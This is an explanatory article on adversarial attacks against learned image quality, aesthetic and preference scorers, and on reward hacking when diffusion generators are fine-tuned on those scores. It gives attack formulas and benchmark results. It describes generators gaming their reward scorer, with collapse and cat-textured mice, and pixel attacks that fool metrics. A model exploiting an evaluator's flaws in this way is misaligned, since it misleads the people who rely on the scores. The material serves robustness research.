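# Attacks on image quality metrics and reward hacking in image generators

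## Image scorers and how generators are trained on them

An image quality metric is a program that takes an image and returns a number meant to match how good the image looks to people. Engineers use these metrics to compare compression methods, cameras and restoration software, because asking people is slow and expensive. In the 2020s, developers of text-to-image generators, which create pictures from written prompts, began using learned metrics to select training images. They also began using the metrics' scores as the reward when fine-tuning a generator, which means training it further towards a particular aim.

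A scorer is any learned model that gives an image a number for quality, beauty, similarity or preference. Scorers match human judgement imperfectly, and optimising against them tends to exploit their errors. Someone who can edit an image's pixels can raise its score with changes too small to see, and a generator can learn during training to score well without producing better images. How similar these two failures are depends on how the scorers are built and how training uses them.

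### Four kinds of scorer

A full-reference metric measures how far an image departs from a given original, such as a photograph before compression. Simple pixel comparisons do this badly because blurring a picture changes its pixel values only slightly, yet people notice it at once. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced LPIPS, which compares the internal activations that two images produce in a neural network trained to recognise objects. The more similar the activations, the smaller the distance between the images. To match human judgement more closely, the researchers showed people a patch of 64 by 64 pixels with two distorted versions and asked which version was closer to the original. They collected about 484,000 such judgements and used part of them to learn how much weight to give each layer of the network.

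A no-reference metric rates an image without comparing it to an original, which often doesn't exist. *Blind Image Quality Assessment via Vision-Language Correspondence* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) introduced one called LIQE. It builds on CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images and texts into vectors so that the vectors for a picture and its caption point in similar directions. LIQE uses 495 descriptions, one for each combination of nine scenes, eleven kinds of distortion and five quality levels from "bad" to "perfect". CLIP measures how well the image matches each description, LIQE converts the matches into probabilities, and the score is the average quality level, weighted by those probabilities. The team trained LIQE on six existing datasets that give each picture a mean opinion score, the average of many people's ratings. On held-out images from one of them, KonIQ-10k, LIQE's ranking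 had a correlation of 0.919 with the human ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement.

An aesthetic predictor learns from people's ratings to estimate how attractive an image is, rather than its technical quality. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes the LAION aesthetic predictor, the one that later work most often uses as a reward. Its training data combine ratings of AI-generated images, logos and contest photographs on a scale from 1 to 10. The predictor computes a weighted sum of the entries in CLIP's vector for the image. Larger networks fitted the ratings slightly better, but Schuhmann's team kept this linear model because its rankings looked best to them.

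A preference reward model learns from people's choices between generated images, usually with the prompt as a second input. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a web application in which users typed a prompt, saw two images and picked one or declared a tie. They then fine-tuned CLIP on 583,747 of these examples. The resulting scorer, PickScore, multiplies CLIP's vector for the prompt $c$ by its vector for the image $x$:

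$$s(x,c) = T \, E_{\text{text}}(c)\cdot E_{\text{image}}(x)$$

where $T$ is a learned constant. The model's probability that a user picks $x_1$ over $x_2$ is

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2) = \frac{e^{s(x_1,c)}}{e^{s(x_1,c)}+e^{s(x_2,c)}}$$

and training adjusts CLIP until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The probability depends only on the difference between two scores, and training applies it only to pairs of images that existing generators produced. Nothing in the procedure fixes the score of an image unlike any in the dataset.

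On new prompts, PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for both an aesthetic predictor and random guessing. The experts did not know what the user had in mind when typing the prompt, so the comparison reflects the difficulty of guessing a stranger's wishes as much as the strength of the model. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses PickScore's dataset to fit a separate reward to each of 631 users.

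### Shared backbones

LIQE, the LAION predictor and PickScore measure different things, but all three are built on CLIP. The pretrained network a scorer is built on is called its backbone. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, fine-tuned the same size of CLIP as PickScore with the same form of loss, but on the choices of hired annotators. They updated only the last 20 layers of the image encoder and the last 11 of the text encoder. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, used BLIP, another image-text model, as the backbone and added a small network that outputs a single number. They also froze part of the backbone, because the scorer otherwise overfitted quickly.

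More recent scorers use multimodal language models, which take images as well as text. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) argued that CLIP and BLIP extract too little from an image, and instead put a small network on top of the language model Qwen2-VL. HPSv3 produces a mean score and a spread for each image, to allow for disagreement among annotators. UnifiedReward, from *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* by Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025), takes a written request to score an image or pick the better of two, and answers in words. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) extends this to a model that writes out a chain of reasoning before its answer.

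| Scorer | Kind | Backbone | Human judgements | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | Full-reference | Object-recognition networks such as AlexNet and VGG | 484,000 comparisons | Zhang and colleagues |
| LIQE | No-reference | CLIP | Mean opinion scores from six datasets | Zhang and colleagues |
| LAION predictor (V2) | Aesthetic | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Ratings of generated images, logos and photographs | Schuhmann |
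| PickScore | Preference | CLIP ViT-H/14 | 583,747 choices | Kirstain and colleagues |
| HPSv2 | Preference | CLIP ViT-H/14 | 798,090 choices | Wu and colleagues |
| ImageReward | Preference | BLIP | 136,892 comparisons | Xu and colleagues |
| HPSv3 | Preference | Qwen2-VL | 1.17 million comparisons | Ma and colleagues |
| UnifiedReward | Preference, also for video | A multimodal language model | About 236,000 samples | Wang and colleagues |

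Aesthetic predictors have also been used to select data for other scorers and for generators. Ma and colleagues used one to choose the photographs that mark the top of HPSv3's quality range. Schuhmann reports that the developers of Stable Diffusion V1, the open generator used in many of the early experiments, trained it on images that the LAION predictor had scored 5 or higher. The generator therefore already favoured images that the predictor scores highly before anyone fine-tuned it on those scores.

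### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most of the generators in this literature are diffusion models. Developers train them by adding random noise to real pictures and teaching a network to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise, estimates the noise in it using the prompt as a guide, removes a portion, and repeats this for a few dozen steps. If the sampler adds no fresh noise during these steps, the prompt and the starting noise determine the picture. The whole process is then a function $G_\theta(z,c)$, where $z$ is the starting noise, called the diffusion latent, $c$ is the prompt, and $\theta$ is the network's weights. Flow-matching models, which are closely related, learn a velocity that carries the noise to the finished picture along a smooth path.

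### Two ways to train on a score

The handbook *Generative Diffusion Modeling* (2024) sorts reward fine-tuning methods by whether they use the scorer's gradient. The gradient measures how much a slight change to each pixel would change the score.

Direct reward fine-tuning adjusts the generator's weights using the gradient of the score. The scorer and the generator are both neural networks, so the chain rule can carry this gradient back through the image to those weights. The main obstacle is memory, since the computer must store intermediate results from every denoising step. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, estimated that a naive version would need about a terabyte of GPU memory. They reduced this to 15 gigabytes by recomputing intermediate results when needed and by using LoRA, which trains small added matrices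 while the original weights stay fixed.

The main direct methods differ in how many denoising steps the gradient passes through. ReFL, published by Xu and colleagues with ImageReward, uses a single step. It stops a 40-step run at a random point after step 30, predicts the finished image and scores that prediction, because ImageReward's scores begin to separate good runs from bad ones only around step 30. DRaFT, introduced in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023), can send the gradient through all 50 sampling steps, but the gradients then tended to explode, and using only the last step gave better results for the same amount of computing. Xu and colleagues had found training on only the last step unstable, so the best choice of steps evidently depends on details of the set-up. AlignProp, by Prabhudesai and colleagues, sends the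 gradient through a random number of steps, because when it went through all of them the generator collapsed within two passes through the data and produced the same image for every prompt.

Policy-gradient fine-tuning needs only the score itself. DDPO, by Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treats each denoising step as a decision with some randomness in it. The generator makes a batch of images, the scorer $f$ scores the finished ones, and the update follows

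$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\; f(x_0,c)\right]$$

Here $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$ is the probability of the step the generator took, and $x_0$ is the finished image. Training makes steps from high-scoring runs more likely. The score is only a multiplier, so it can come from any source. Black and colleagues used the LAION predictor, the JPEG file size, and a comparison of the prompt with a vision-language model's description of the image. Scorers that answer in words, such as UnifiedReward, can be used for the same reason.

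Clark and colleagues raised the LAION score more than 200 times faster with DRaFT, which uses the reward's gradient, than with DDPO, which does not. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) also describes gradient-based methods as faster, and it covers a hybrid that trains a differentiable substitute to imitate a reward with no usable gradient.

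Much of the newer work follows Flow-GRPO, which adapts a reinforcement learning method from language models. According to Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, it has led to more than 200 papers since mid-2025. Flow-GRPO draws a group of images for one prompt and turns each score $r_i$ into an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

so that images above the group's average gain probability and images below it lose some. Flow-matching models normally sample without randomness, which leaves nothing to compare within a run, so the method adds noise at each step. DanceGRPO belongs to the same family, and *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) treats DDPO and GRPO together as policy-gradient methods on the denoising process. The division by the standard deviation has a side effect. Two images that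 score 22.1 and 22.2 receive the same advantages as two that score 18 and 26, so a difference too small to mean anything to a viewer can push the generator as hard as a large one.

A scorer can also influence training more indirectly. Wang and colleagues used UnifiedReward to pick a better and a worse image from several generated ones, then trained the generator on those pairs as if people had chosen them.

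### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when the score a generator is trained on rises but people judge the images to be no better, or worse. A rising score can also reflect real improvement. In Clark and colleagues' runs on the LAION score, the pictures improved at first, and only later did the generator collapse to producing near-copies of one high-scoring image.

Researchers use the term "reward hacking" in different ways. In *ReNO*, Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024) apply it whenever a reward model gives a high score to an undesirable image, so a single image can be an example. Clark and colleagues apply it to the loss of variety across images, even though each image may still please someone who sees it alone. A study that shows viewers one image at a time could miss this second kind of reward hacking.

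A second scorer is a poor substitute for human viewers. Transfer is the degree to which a gain on one scorer also appears on another. Clark and colleagues found that a generator trained on PickScore also did fairly well on HPSv2. Either better pictures or a weakness that both scorers inherited from CLIP would produce this result, and the scores alone cannot show which explanation is right.

### The attacker's problem and the trainer's problem

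Write $f$ for the scorer. An attacker starts from one image $x$ and looks for an adversarial perturbation $d$, a small change that moves the score while the image looks the same to people. To raise the score, the attacker solves

$$\max_{d}\; f(x+d) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |d_i| \le \varepsilon \;\text{ for every pixel value } i$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. A budget of 4/255 lets each colour value move by at most 4 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. The trainer's problem, in the form that Clark and colleagues give it, is

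$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{c,\,z}\big[\, f(G_\theta(z,c),\,c)\,\big]$$

an average over prompts $c$ and random starting noise $z$.

In direct reward fine-tuning the two problems share their main ingredient. By the chain rule, the trainer's gradient for one image is

$$\nabla_\theta f = \left(\frac{\partial G_\theta}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_x f$$

and $\nabla_x f$, the direction in pixel space along which the score rises fastest, is exactly what a gradient-based attacker follows. Policy-gradient fine-tuning never computes it and has to find high scores by sampling.

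The attacker adjusts the pixels of one picture, while the trainer adjusts the weights that produce every picture, so a change that raises the score for one prompt also alters the output for others. Eyring and colleagues take an intermediate approach, leaving the weights alone and searching for the starting noise $z$ that gives the best score for one prompt. They stop after at most 50 steps because the true optimum may be an adversarial image that exploits the scorers.

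The limits on the search also differ. The attacker can change the original image's pixel values only by a set amount. The trainer has no original image to stay close to, and the search is limited instead by the range of images the generator can produce, the length of training, and any penalty for drifting from the original model.

Finally, an attacker must hide the change from people, whereas a trainer wants visible change, and the training objective has no term that separates improvement from damage. For example, Clark and colleagues replaced the scorer with an ordinary image classifier and rewarded the generator for drawing animals that the classifier would label "cat". Given the prompt "mouse", the fine-tuned generator drew a mouse shape covered in visibly cat-like texture.

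## Attacks on metrics that score one image

An attacker can raise a no-reference metric's score by following its gradient and making tiny changes to the pixel values. An image contains hundreds of thousands of these values, so the small effects of the changes add up.

### Why tiny changes suffice

Write $g$ for the gradient of the scorer $f$ at the image $x$, with one entry $g_i$ for each pixel value. For a small enough change $d$, the scorer is close to linear:

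$$f(x+d) \approx f(x) + \sum_i g_i d_i$$

Each pixel value contributes its own term to the sum, and the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ limits each $d_i$ separately, so the attacker can maximise the terms one by one. The best choice moves every pixel value by the full budget, upwards where $g_i$ is positive and downwards where it is negative:

$$d_i = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(g_i), \qquad \text{gain} = \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_1$$

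The sum of absolute values, $\lVert g\rVert_1$, is the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm.

Take a colour image of 512 by 384 pixels. With three colour values per pixel it has 589,824 values in all. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1, that every entry of the gradient has size 0.0001, and that the budget is 4/255. Changing a single value by the full budget moves the score by less than two millionths of a point. Changing all of them in the right directions gives

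$$\frac{4}{255}\times 0.0001 \times 589{,}824 \approx 0.93$$

On a five-level scale such as LIQE's, that is almost a full level of quality.

Random noise of the same size does almost nothing. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change in the score is

$$\frac{4}{255}\times 0.0001 \times \sqrt{589{,}824} \approx 0.0012$$

The square root of 589,824 is 768, so the computed perturbation changes the score 768 times as much as the random one, although both change every pixel value by the same amount. A metric's scores can therefore stay steady on grainy photographs even if the metric is easy to attack.

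How much an attack can raise a score depends on the size of the metric's gradient as well as the number of pixels. A scorer that returned an image's average brightness would have gradient entries of 1/589,824, and the same attack would raise its output by only 4/255, or about 0.016. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on No Reference Image Quality Models* (2024) therefore proposes training metrics to have smaller gradients.

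The linear formula also implies that an attacker can lower a score as much as raise it by reversing the sign of each pixel change. Real scorers are linear only for small changes. The gradient changes as the pixel values change, so one large step can overshoot.

### From one gradient step to a trained attacker

The single step derived above is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which researchers first used against image classifiers. *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* (Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues, 2023) tests FGSM and eight other attacks on 15 metrics. FGSM is meant to raise scores, but on average it lowered them for two of the metrics, HyperIQA and Linearity.

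Iterated attacks correct for this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one:

$$x_{t+1} = \text{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x f(x_t))\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the clipping keeps each pixel value within $\varepsilon$ of the original. In the same tests, this attack raised all 15 metrics and shifted each one further than the single step did. A variant that carries momentum from one step to the next did slightly worse on 13 of the 15.

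The drawback is that these attacks are slow. Someone who wants to cheat in a public comparison of video encoders has to run the attack inside the encoder, and these comparisons often measure speed too. Shumitskaya, Antsiferova and Vatolin (2023), in *Fast Adversarial CNN-based Perturbation Attack on No-Reference Image Quality Metrics*, timed several attacks on the metrics Linearity, VSFA and MDTVSFA. Ten steps of an iterated attack by Korhonen and You raised the scores by 21%, 42% and 39%, but took between one and five seconds per image. A single step took about a tenth of the time and raised them by 6%, 11% and 20%.

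A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker computes in advance to raise the average score over a training set, then adds to every new image. Antsiferova and colleagues built such patterns by averaging the one-step perturbations of many images, by optimising the pattern directly, and by training a network to generate it. In Shumitskaya and colleagues' comparison, adding a precomputed pattern took 11 milliseconds and raised the three metrics by 23%, 22% and 29%. Because the pattern does not adapt to the image, it also covers smooth areas such as clear sky, where it is easier to see than on foliage.

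Shumitskaya and colleagues' own attack, FACPA, trains a network $h$ to produce a different perturbation for each image. Training maximises the average gain over $N$ images:

$$\max_h\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[f(x_i + h(x_i)) - f(x_i)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad |h(x_i)| \le \varepsilon \;\text{ at every pixel value}$$

The FACPA attack uses a separate network for each metric, trained on 10,000 photographs. It raised scores on three metrics by 32%, 31% and 40%, taking 15 milliseconds per image. This set-up is close to direct reward fine-tuning, except that a limit on how much the attack can change an image keeps each output close to a real photograph.

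That budget was 10/255, 2.5 times the budget in the worked example. The study compared the attacks' gains and running times without making sure they did equal visible damage to the images, and it reports no test with viewers.

### Hiding the change from people

A limit on how much each pixel value can change is a poor guide to what people notice. *Robustness as Architecture* (Meleshin, Chistyakova and colleagues, 2025) defines an attack by a limit of this general kind and treats that limit as ensuring that the change is invisible. But *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports plainly visible noise from an attack that changed each pixel value by at most 8/255 of the full range. The attack targeted BRISQUE, a metric that relies on hand-designed statistics of natural photographs.

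Visible noise matters more in attacks on quality metrics than in attacks on classifiers. Adding noise to a photograph of a cat does not change the correct label, so a classifier is wrong if its label changes. But visible noise makes the photograph worse, so the correct quality score changes too. The metric's error is then hard to measure without new ratings from people.

Several attacks are designed to put the change where people are least likely to notice it. Korhonen and You multiplied the gradient by a map of local detail, computed with an edge filter, so that most of the change fell in textured areas. Shumitskaya, Antsiferova and Vatolin (2024), in *IOI*, combined this idea with a single gradient step (FGSM). Their attack restricts the FGSM perturbation to the fine detail of the image, then scales it by a map of local contrast that is zero in smooth regions. On still images it raised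 three metrics by 7% to 8% of their range and took about 0.03 seconds per image.

For video, they found that one attack step on every frame raised the average score more than ten steps on every tenth frame, for the same computing time. Attacks on video classifiers sometimes succeed by altering a few frames, but a video's quality score is usually an average over all of them.

In the IOI study, 685 participants saw pairs of attacked versions of the same video and chose the one that looked better. The study used 12 short videos attacked with IOI and with earlier methods, with each method adjusted to reach the same gain in one step. In quality scores computed from the 8,220 answers, IOI scored 2.97 and no other method scored above 2.16. FACPA scored 0.87 and the universal perturbation 0.19.

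Participants judged that IOI did less visible damage than the other attacks, but they compared attacked videos only with each other, not with the original. The test therefore can't establish that the damage is invisible, despite the attack's full name, "Invisible One-Iteration". IOI's advantage also depends on limiting attacks to one step. When Shumitskaya and colleagues allowed 20 steps on still images, most of the methods scored nearly the same on full-reference metrics.

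Zhang and colleagues did compare attacked images with their originals. They replaced the fixed budget with a penalty and looked for images that maximise

$$-D(x,x_0) + \lambda\,\big(f(x)-q_0\big)^2$$

where $x_0$ is the original image, $q_0$ is the rating people gave it, and $D$ is a full-reference metric. A larger $\lambda$ allows more visible changes in return for a larger error. The square means that the attack may push the score in either direction.

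No full-reference metric reliably predicts what people can see, so the researchers asked viewers. They started from 12 images with varying compression, blur or noise, and attacked four no-reference metrics using four choices of $D$. For each combination of image, metric and $D$, they produced 32 versions with different values of $\lambda$. Fifteen people saw each version and its original for one second each, with a grey screen in between, and said whether the two looked different. A version counted as invisible if viewers failed to tell it from the original 75% of the time. The researchers kept the invisible version with the largest error for each combination, which gave 192 images.

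Before the attack, all four metrics ranked the images much as people did, with rank correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. When the researchers added the attacked copies to the originals, the correlations for BRISQUE, CORNIA and Ma19 fell to between 0.01 and 0.24. The correlation for UNIQUE, a deep network trained on six rated datasets, fell to between −0.18 and −0.10. Correlations this low suggest that the attack did more than randomize the copies' scores. Zhang and colleagues found it easier to raise the scores of poor images and lower those of good ones, which tends to reverse the ranking. In an example from *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on No Reference Image Quality Models*, the same attack led a network called DBCNN to give a score of 98.6 to an image that people had rated 30.9.

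Nearly all the changes to pixel values in the 192 images were smaller than 4/255. This is the best evidence in the literature on these metrics that invisible changes can cause large errors in the scores, although the images came from only 12 originals. Viewers also saw each picture for only a second, and a little extra noise is harder to spot in a photograph that is already blurred or compressed. Someone who could switch between the two versions might notice more.

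BRISQUE failed badly even though it uses hand-designed statistics rather than the deep networks commonly blamed for such failures. UNIQUE, which does use a deep network, was the least stable of the four metrics, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that its large number of parameters lets it overfit the rated datasets.

Researchers disagree about how to measure the success of an attack. Zhang and colleagues looked mainly at rank correlation. Shumitskaya and colleagues object that an attacker who raises every score by the same amount leaves the ranking intact, so a check based on correlation would miss the attack. They measure the average gain instead. *Beyond Score Changes* (2024) describes an attack that makes the rank correlation negative while also changing the scores of individual images substantially. The average gain is the closer analogue to reward hacking, because training a generator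 on a score pushes it to raise that score on every image.

### Attacks without the metric's gradient

All the attacks described so far assume white-box access, where the attacker has the metric's code and weights. This is often realistic, since organisers of public comparisons usually announce which metrics they use. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and read the scores, or must prepare the attack on a different metric and hope it also works on the target metric.

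Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks Against Image Quality Assessment Models*, describe their work as the first attempt at black-box attacks on no-reference metrics. In the IOI study, the researchers replaced the gradient step with Square Attack, a black-box method that finds a perturbation by random search, and kept the steps that hide the change. The gain on the metric PaQ-2-PiQ fell from 7.33% to 1.21%, and the time per image rose from 0.028 seconds to 40 seconds. Even a gain of 1% can matter, because teams in some competitions compete over differences of a tenth of a percent.

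Attacks made against one metric transfer poorly to others. IOI images that raised PaQ-2-PiQ scores by 7.33% lowered HyperIQA scores by 3.56% and TReS scores by 6.25%. The perceptual attack also transferred poorly. When Zhang and colleagues gave images made against one metric to the other three, the rank correlations stayed between 0.61 and 0.98. Perturbations made against CORNIA were concentrated along edges and in strong textures, while those made against Ma19 formed blocks on the main objects.

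Shumitskaya and colleagues suggest that an attack on one classifier often works on another because classifiers tend to rely on the part of the picture that contains the object. Quality metrics can use different regions to reach similar scores, which may make attacks less likely to transfer between them. The metrics in these transfer tests also had very different architectures, so the results may not carry over to scorers that share a backbone.

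Work on transfer has continued. *SEGA* (2025) presents a black-box attack that uses an ensemble and aims specifically at transfer between no-reference metrics.

### Fifteen metrics compared

The study by Antsiferova and colleagues remains the main systematic comparison of how well no-reference metrics resist attack. It covers 13 image metrics and two video metrics. The team trained the universal perturbations on three datasets and tested all the attacks on three others. The test sets contained 1,000 still images, 24 videos with about 10,000 frames, and 11,346 three-frame sequences. The benchmark took about 2,000 GPU hours.

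All nine attacks were meant to raise the score: the single step, three iterated versions of it, the three kinds of universal perturbation, Korhonen and You's texture masking, and a method that holds the mean squared difference from the original fixed. To make the metrics comparable, the team rescaled each one so that its scores before the attack ran from 0 to 1, then mapped them all onto a common distribution.

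The table gives four of the results. The average gain is the mean rise in the rescaled score over all attacks. The robustness score is the average base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the largest possible change to the actual change, so higher is better. The last two columns give the energy distance between the score distributions before and after two of the attacks, with a minus sign where scores fell.

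| Metric | Average gain | Robustness score | Shift under iterated gradient steps | Shift under an optimised universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 0.104 | 0.986 | 1.403 | −0.390 |
| NIMA | 0.170 | 1.152 | 1.203 | −0.024 |
| RankIQA | 0.184 | 0.843 | 1.063 | 0.295 |
| HyperIQA | 0.232 | 0.740 | 1.366 | 0.072 |
| MetaIQA | 0.241 | 1.168 | 1.307 | 0.183 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.256 | 0.702 | 0.836 | 0.632 |
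| MDTVSFA (video) | 0.279 | 0.990 | 1.011 | 0.756 |
| KonCept512 | 0.328 | 0.584 | 1.248 | 0.419 |
| WSP | 0.380 | 0.893 | 1.260 | 0.784 |
| TReS | 0.433 | 0.320 | 1.223 | 0.691 |
| PaQ-2-PiQ | 0.521 | 0.449 | 1.190 | 0.943 |
| SPAQ | 0.671 | 0.493 | 1.514 | 0.605 |
| Linearity | 0.683 | 0.267 | 1.284 | 1.022 |
| VSFA (video) | 0.899 | 0.659 | 2.054 | 1.151 |
| FPR | 2.591 | −0.229 | 3.344 | 1.705 |

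Antsiferova and colleagues concluded that every metric was vulnerable, and found MANIQA, MetaIQA, NIMA, RankIQA and MDTVSFA the most resistant. Judging by MetaIQA's robustness score, the attacks typically moved its output about one fifteenth as far as it could have moved. At the other extreme, the attacks raised FPR's scores by more than two and a half times their normal range. FPR predicts the features of an undamaged version of the picture and compares the real picture with them.

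The averages hide large differences between attacks. MANIQA had the smallest average gain, partly because universal perturbations lowered its scores, but it was the fourth most vulnerable of the 15 metrics to iterated gradient steps. CLIP-IQA, which uses CLIP to compare the image with written descriptions, resisted iterated steps best but did worse than several other metrics against universal perturbations. For choosing a reward for direct fine-tuning, the column for iterated steps is more relevant than the overall average, because direct fine-tuning also follows the gradient repeatedly.

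The team found that most of the resistant metrics crop or resize the image before scoring it. MetaIQA does neither, but it has a relatively small backbone and was trained beforehand on many specific kinds of distortion. These features may explain the resistance, but the comparison can't confirm that because the 15 metrics differ in many ways at once.

The benchmark used three simple full-reference measures, rather than human viewers, to estimate visible damage. One of them, SSIM, compares local brightness, contrast and structure. The team chose simple formulas because they are harder to attack than learned metrics. All 15 metrics became easier to fool as the attacks did more damage by these measures, so some of the gains in the table probably come from images that people would see as worse.

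The benchmark still accepts new entries. Its website (MSU, 2023), run by the Moscow State University group behind the study, now covers more than 40 metrics, including full-reference ones. The latest listed update, in September 2024, added 23 metrics. The benchmark still uses nine attacks, and its leaderboard lists results for universal and iterated attacks separately. *Guardians of Image Quality* (2024) extends the comparison to defended metrics and includes adaptive attacks.

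### Aesthetic predictors

The earliest of these findings concerns beauty rather than technical quality. In *A deep architecture for unified aesthetic prediction*, Murray and Gordo (2017) trained a network on AVA, about 250,000 photographs from a website where enthusiasts rate each other's work from 1 to 10. The network predicts the distribution of ratings for a photograph, and they computed the mean from that distribution.

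The attack aimed to show which parts of a picture influenced the prediction. For each test photograph, it set a target score distribution slightly better or slightly worse than the predicted one, then adjusted the pixels by gradient descent until the prediction moved towards the target. On most photographs it could raise the predicted mean by up to a point, and sometimes more. A one-point change is about twice the network's typical error on new photographs, which was about half a point.

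The largest changes often fell on faces, foreground objects and areas in focus. Murray and Gordo took this as a sign that the network relies on such content. They describe the altered images as visually indistinguishable from the originals, but they report no perturbation budget or viewer test, so the claim rests on their own inspection.

The attacks on aesthetic predictors could lower a score much further than they could raise it, and in fewer steps. The linear formula predicts no such difference, and the IOI study's single-step attack showed hardly any, raising PaQ-2-PiQ scores by 7.32% and lowering them by 7.61%. The asymmetry must therefore come from how the gradient changes over a longer search. It may also depend on the starting image, as Zhang and colleagues found for quality metrics. Attacks can still raise an aesthetic predictor's score enough to matter.

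### Visible damage that scorers miss

A scorer can also fail in the opposite way, with its score barely changing when an image becomes visibly worse. Linardos, Little and McGuinness (2019), in *MediaEval 2019*, came across a case while altering photographs to protect privacy. They wanted to stop an automatic classifier from recognising the scene without making the pictures less attractive. They measured attractiveness with NIMA, another network trained on AVA.

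Linardos and colleagues applied plain FGSM to 100 images, with a budget of 0.15 (about 38/255), to test how much NIMA's scores fall when images are damaged. The attack ruined the images, but the average score fell only from 4.26 to 3.98. They suggest that NIMA learned about composition and similar qualities from the work of keen photographers, and that its training data contained too little pixel-level noise for it to learn to penalise such noise.

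They describe NIMA as having a low sensitivity to adversarial perturbations, but this doesn't show that NIMA is robust to attacks on itself, because their perturbation followed the gradient of the scene classifier it was meant to fool. Its effect on NIMA was probably closer to that of the random noise in the worked example, where the contributions mostly cancel. When Antsiferova and colleagues followed NIMA's own gradient, the score rose substantially, even though NIMA was among the most resistant metrics in their comparison. NIMA's score can therefore change little when heavy noise ruins a picture, yet change a lot when a much fainter pattern matches its gradient.

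Recent image generators produce similar cases without any attacker. *Banana100* (2026) studies pictures that Nano Banana Pro, an image model from Google, has reproduced up to 100 times in sequence. Each copy is slightly worse than the last, and after enough steps the damage is obvious. The researchers scored the copies with a range of no-reference metrics, compared scores from copies up to 20 places apart in the sequence, and found that the metrics failed to track the decline. They attribute this to noise patterns that the image model introduces. They collected no ratings from viewers because, they argue, people cannot reliably judge the damage done in a single step. They relied instead on the visible decline over many steps.

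Some visible changes to an image can raise its score without improving the picture. *Evaluation of Visual Processing Should Be Human-Centered, Not Metric-Centered* (2026) reports that simple processing tricks such as excessive sharpening can do this with no-reference metrics, because some of them respond to superficial fine detail. These tricks don't require gradients or access to the metric, and a developer who tunes restoration software to score well could introduce them by accident.

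## Attacks on similarity metrics, preference models and multimodal judges

A full-reference metric can be fooled, as a no-reference metric can, even though it has the original image for comparison. Researchers usually test such a metric by asking which of two altered images, A or B, is closer to the original. Suppose people choose A and the metric also ranks A as closer. An attacker then changes A's pixel values slightly until the metric ranks B as closer. If the change is invisible, people still choose A, so the metric is now wrong.

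### Reversing a comparison

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, ran this test on six metrics, including two versions of LPIPS. They used triplets, each an original image with two altered versions, from a held-out part of the LPIPS dataset. Five people had judged each triplet, and the researchers kept only the 12,227 of 36,344 on which all five agreed, which removed the cases where people were unsure.

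Write $D_A$ and $D_B$ for the metric's distances from the original to A and to B. The attack follows the gradient that increases

$$J = \left(\frac{D_B}{D_A+D_B}-1\right)^2 = \left(\frac{D_A}{D_A+D_B}\right)^2$$

which is the square of A's share of the total distance. The ranking flips when that share passes one half. Ghildyal and Liu tried a single gradient step with a budget of up to about 6.4/255, and up to 30 smaller steps with a budget of about 3.8/255. They also tried a one-pixel attack, which needs only the metric's output and searches for one pixel to recolour.

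The table gives the share of rankings that each attack reversed, counting only triplets that the metric had ranked as people did.

| Metric | What it compares | Single step | Up to 30 steps | One pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | Pixel values | 39% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | Local brightness, contrast and structure | 70% | 54% | 18% |
| WaDIQaM-FR | Features from a deep network | 87% | 100% | 31% |
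| LPIPS (AlexNet) | Features from a deep network | 64% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | Features from a deep network | 77% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | Structure and texture in deep features | 27% | 21% | 67% |

L2 measures the difference in pixel values, so a tiny change to an image can change its distance only slightly. Its ranking flips only when A and B were already almost equally far from the original. A metric's flip rate therefore depends on both the gap between the two distances and how easily an attack changes them. For example, LPIPS with AlexNet flipped on 99% of the triplets where it had disagreed with people before the attack. The average gap on those triplets was 0.024, compared with 0.169 on the rest.

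Even so, small gaps can't plausibly explain the results for LPIPS and WaDIQaM-FR. The iterative attack reversed WaDIQaM-FR's ranking on all but 15 of 10,191 triplets while changing the typical pixel value by less than 1 on the 0–255 brightness scale. The gradient attacks flipped DISTS's rankings about as rarely as L2's, although DISTS uses a deep network, as LPIPS and WaDIQaM-FR do, and agreed with people much more often than L2 did.

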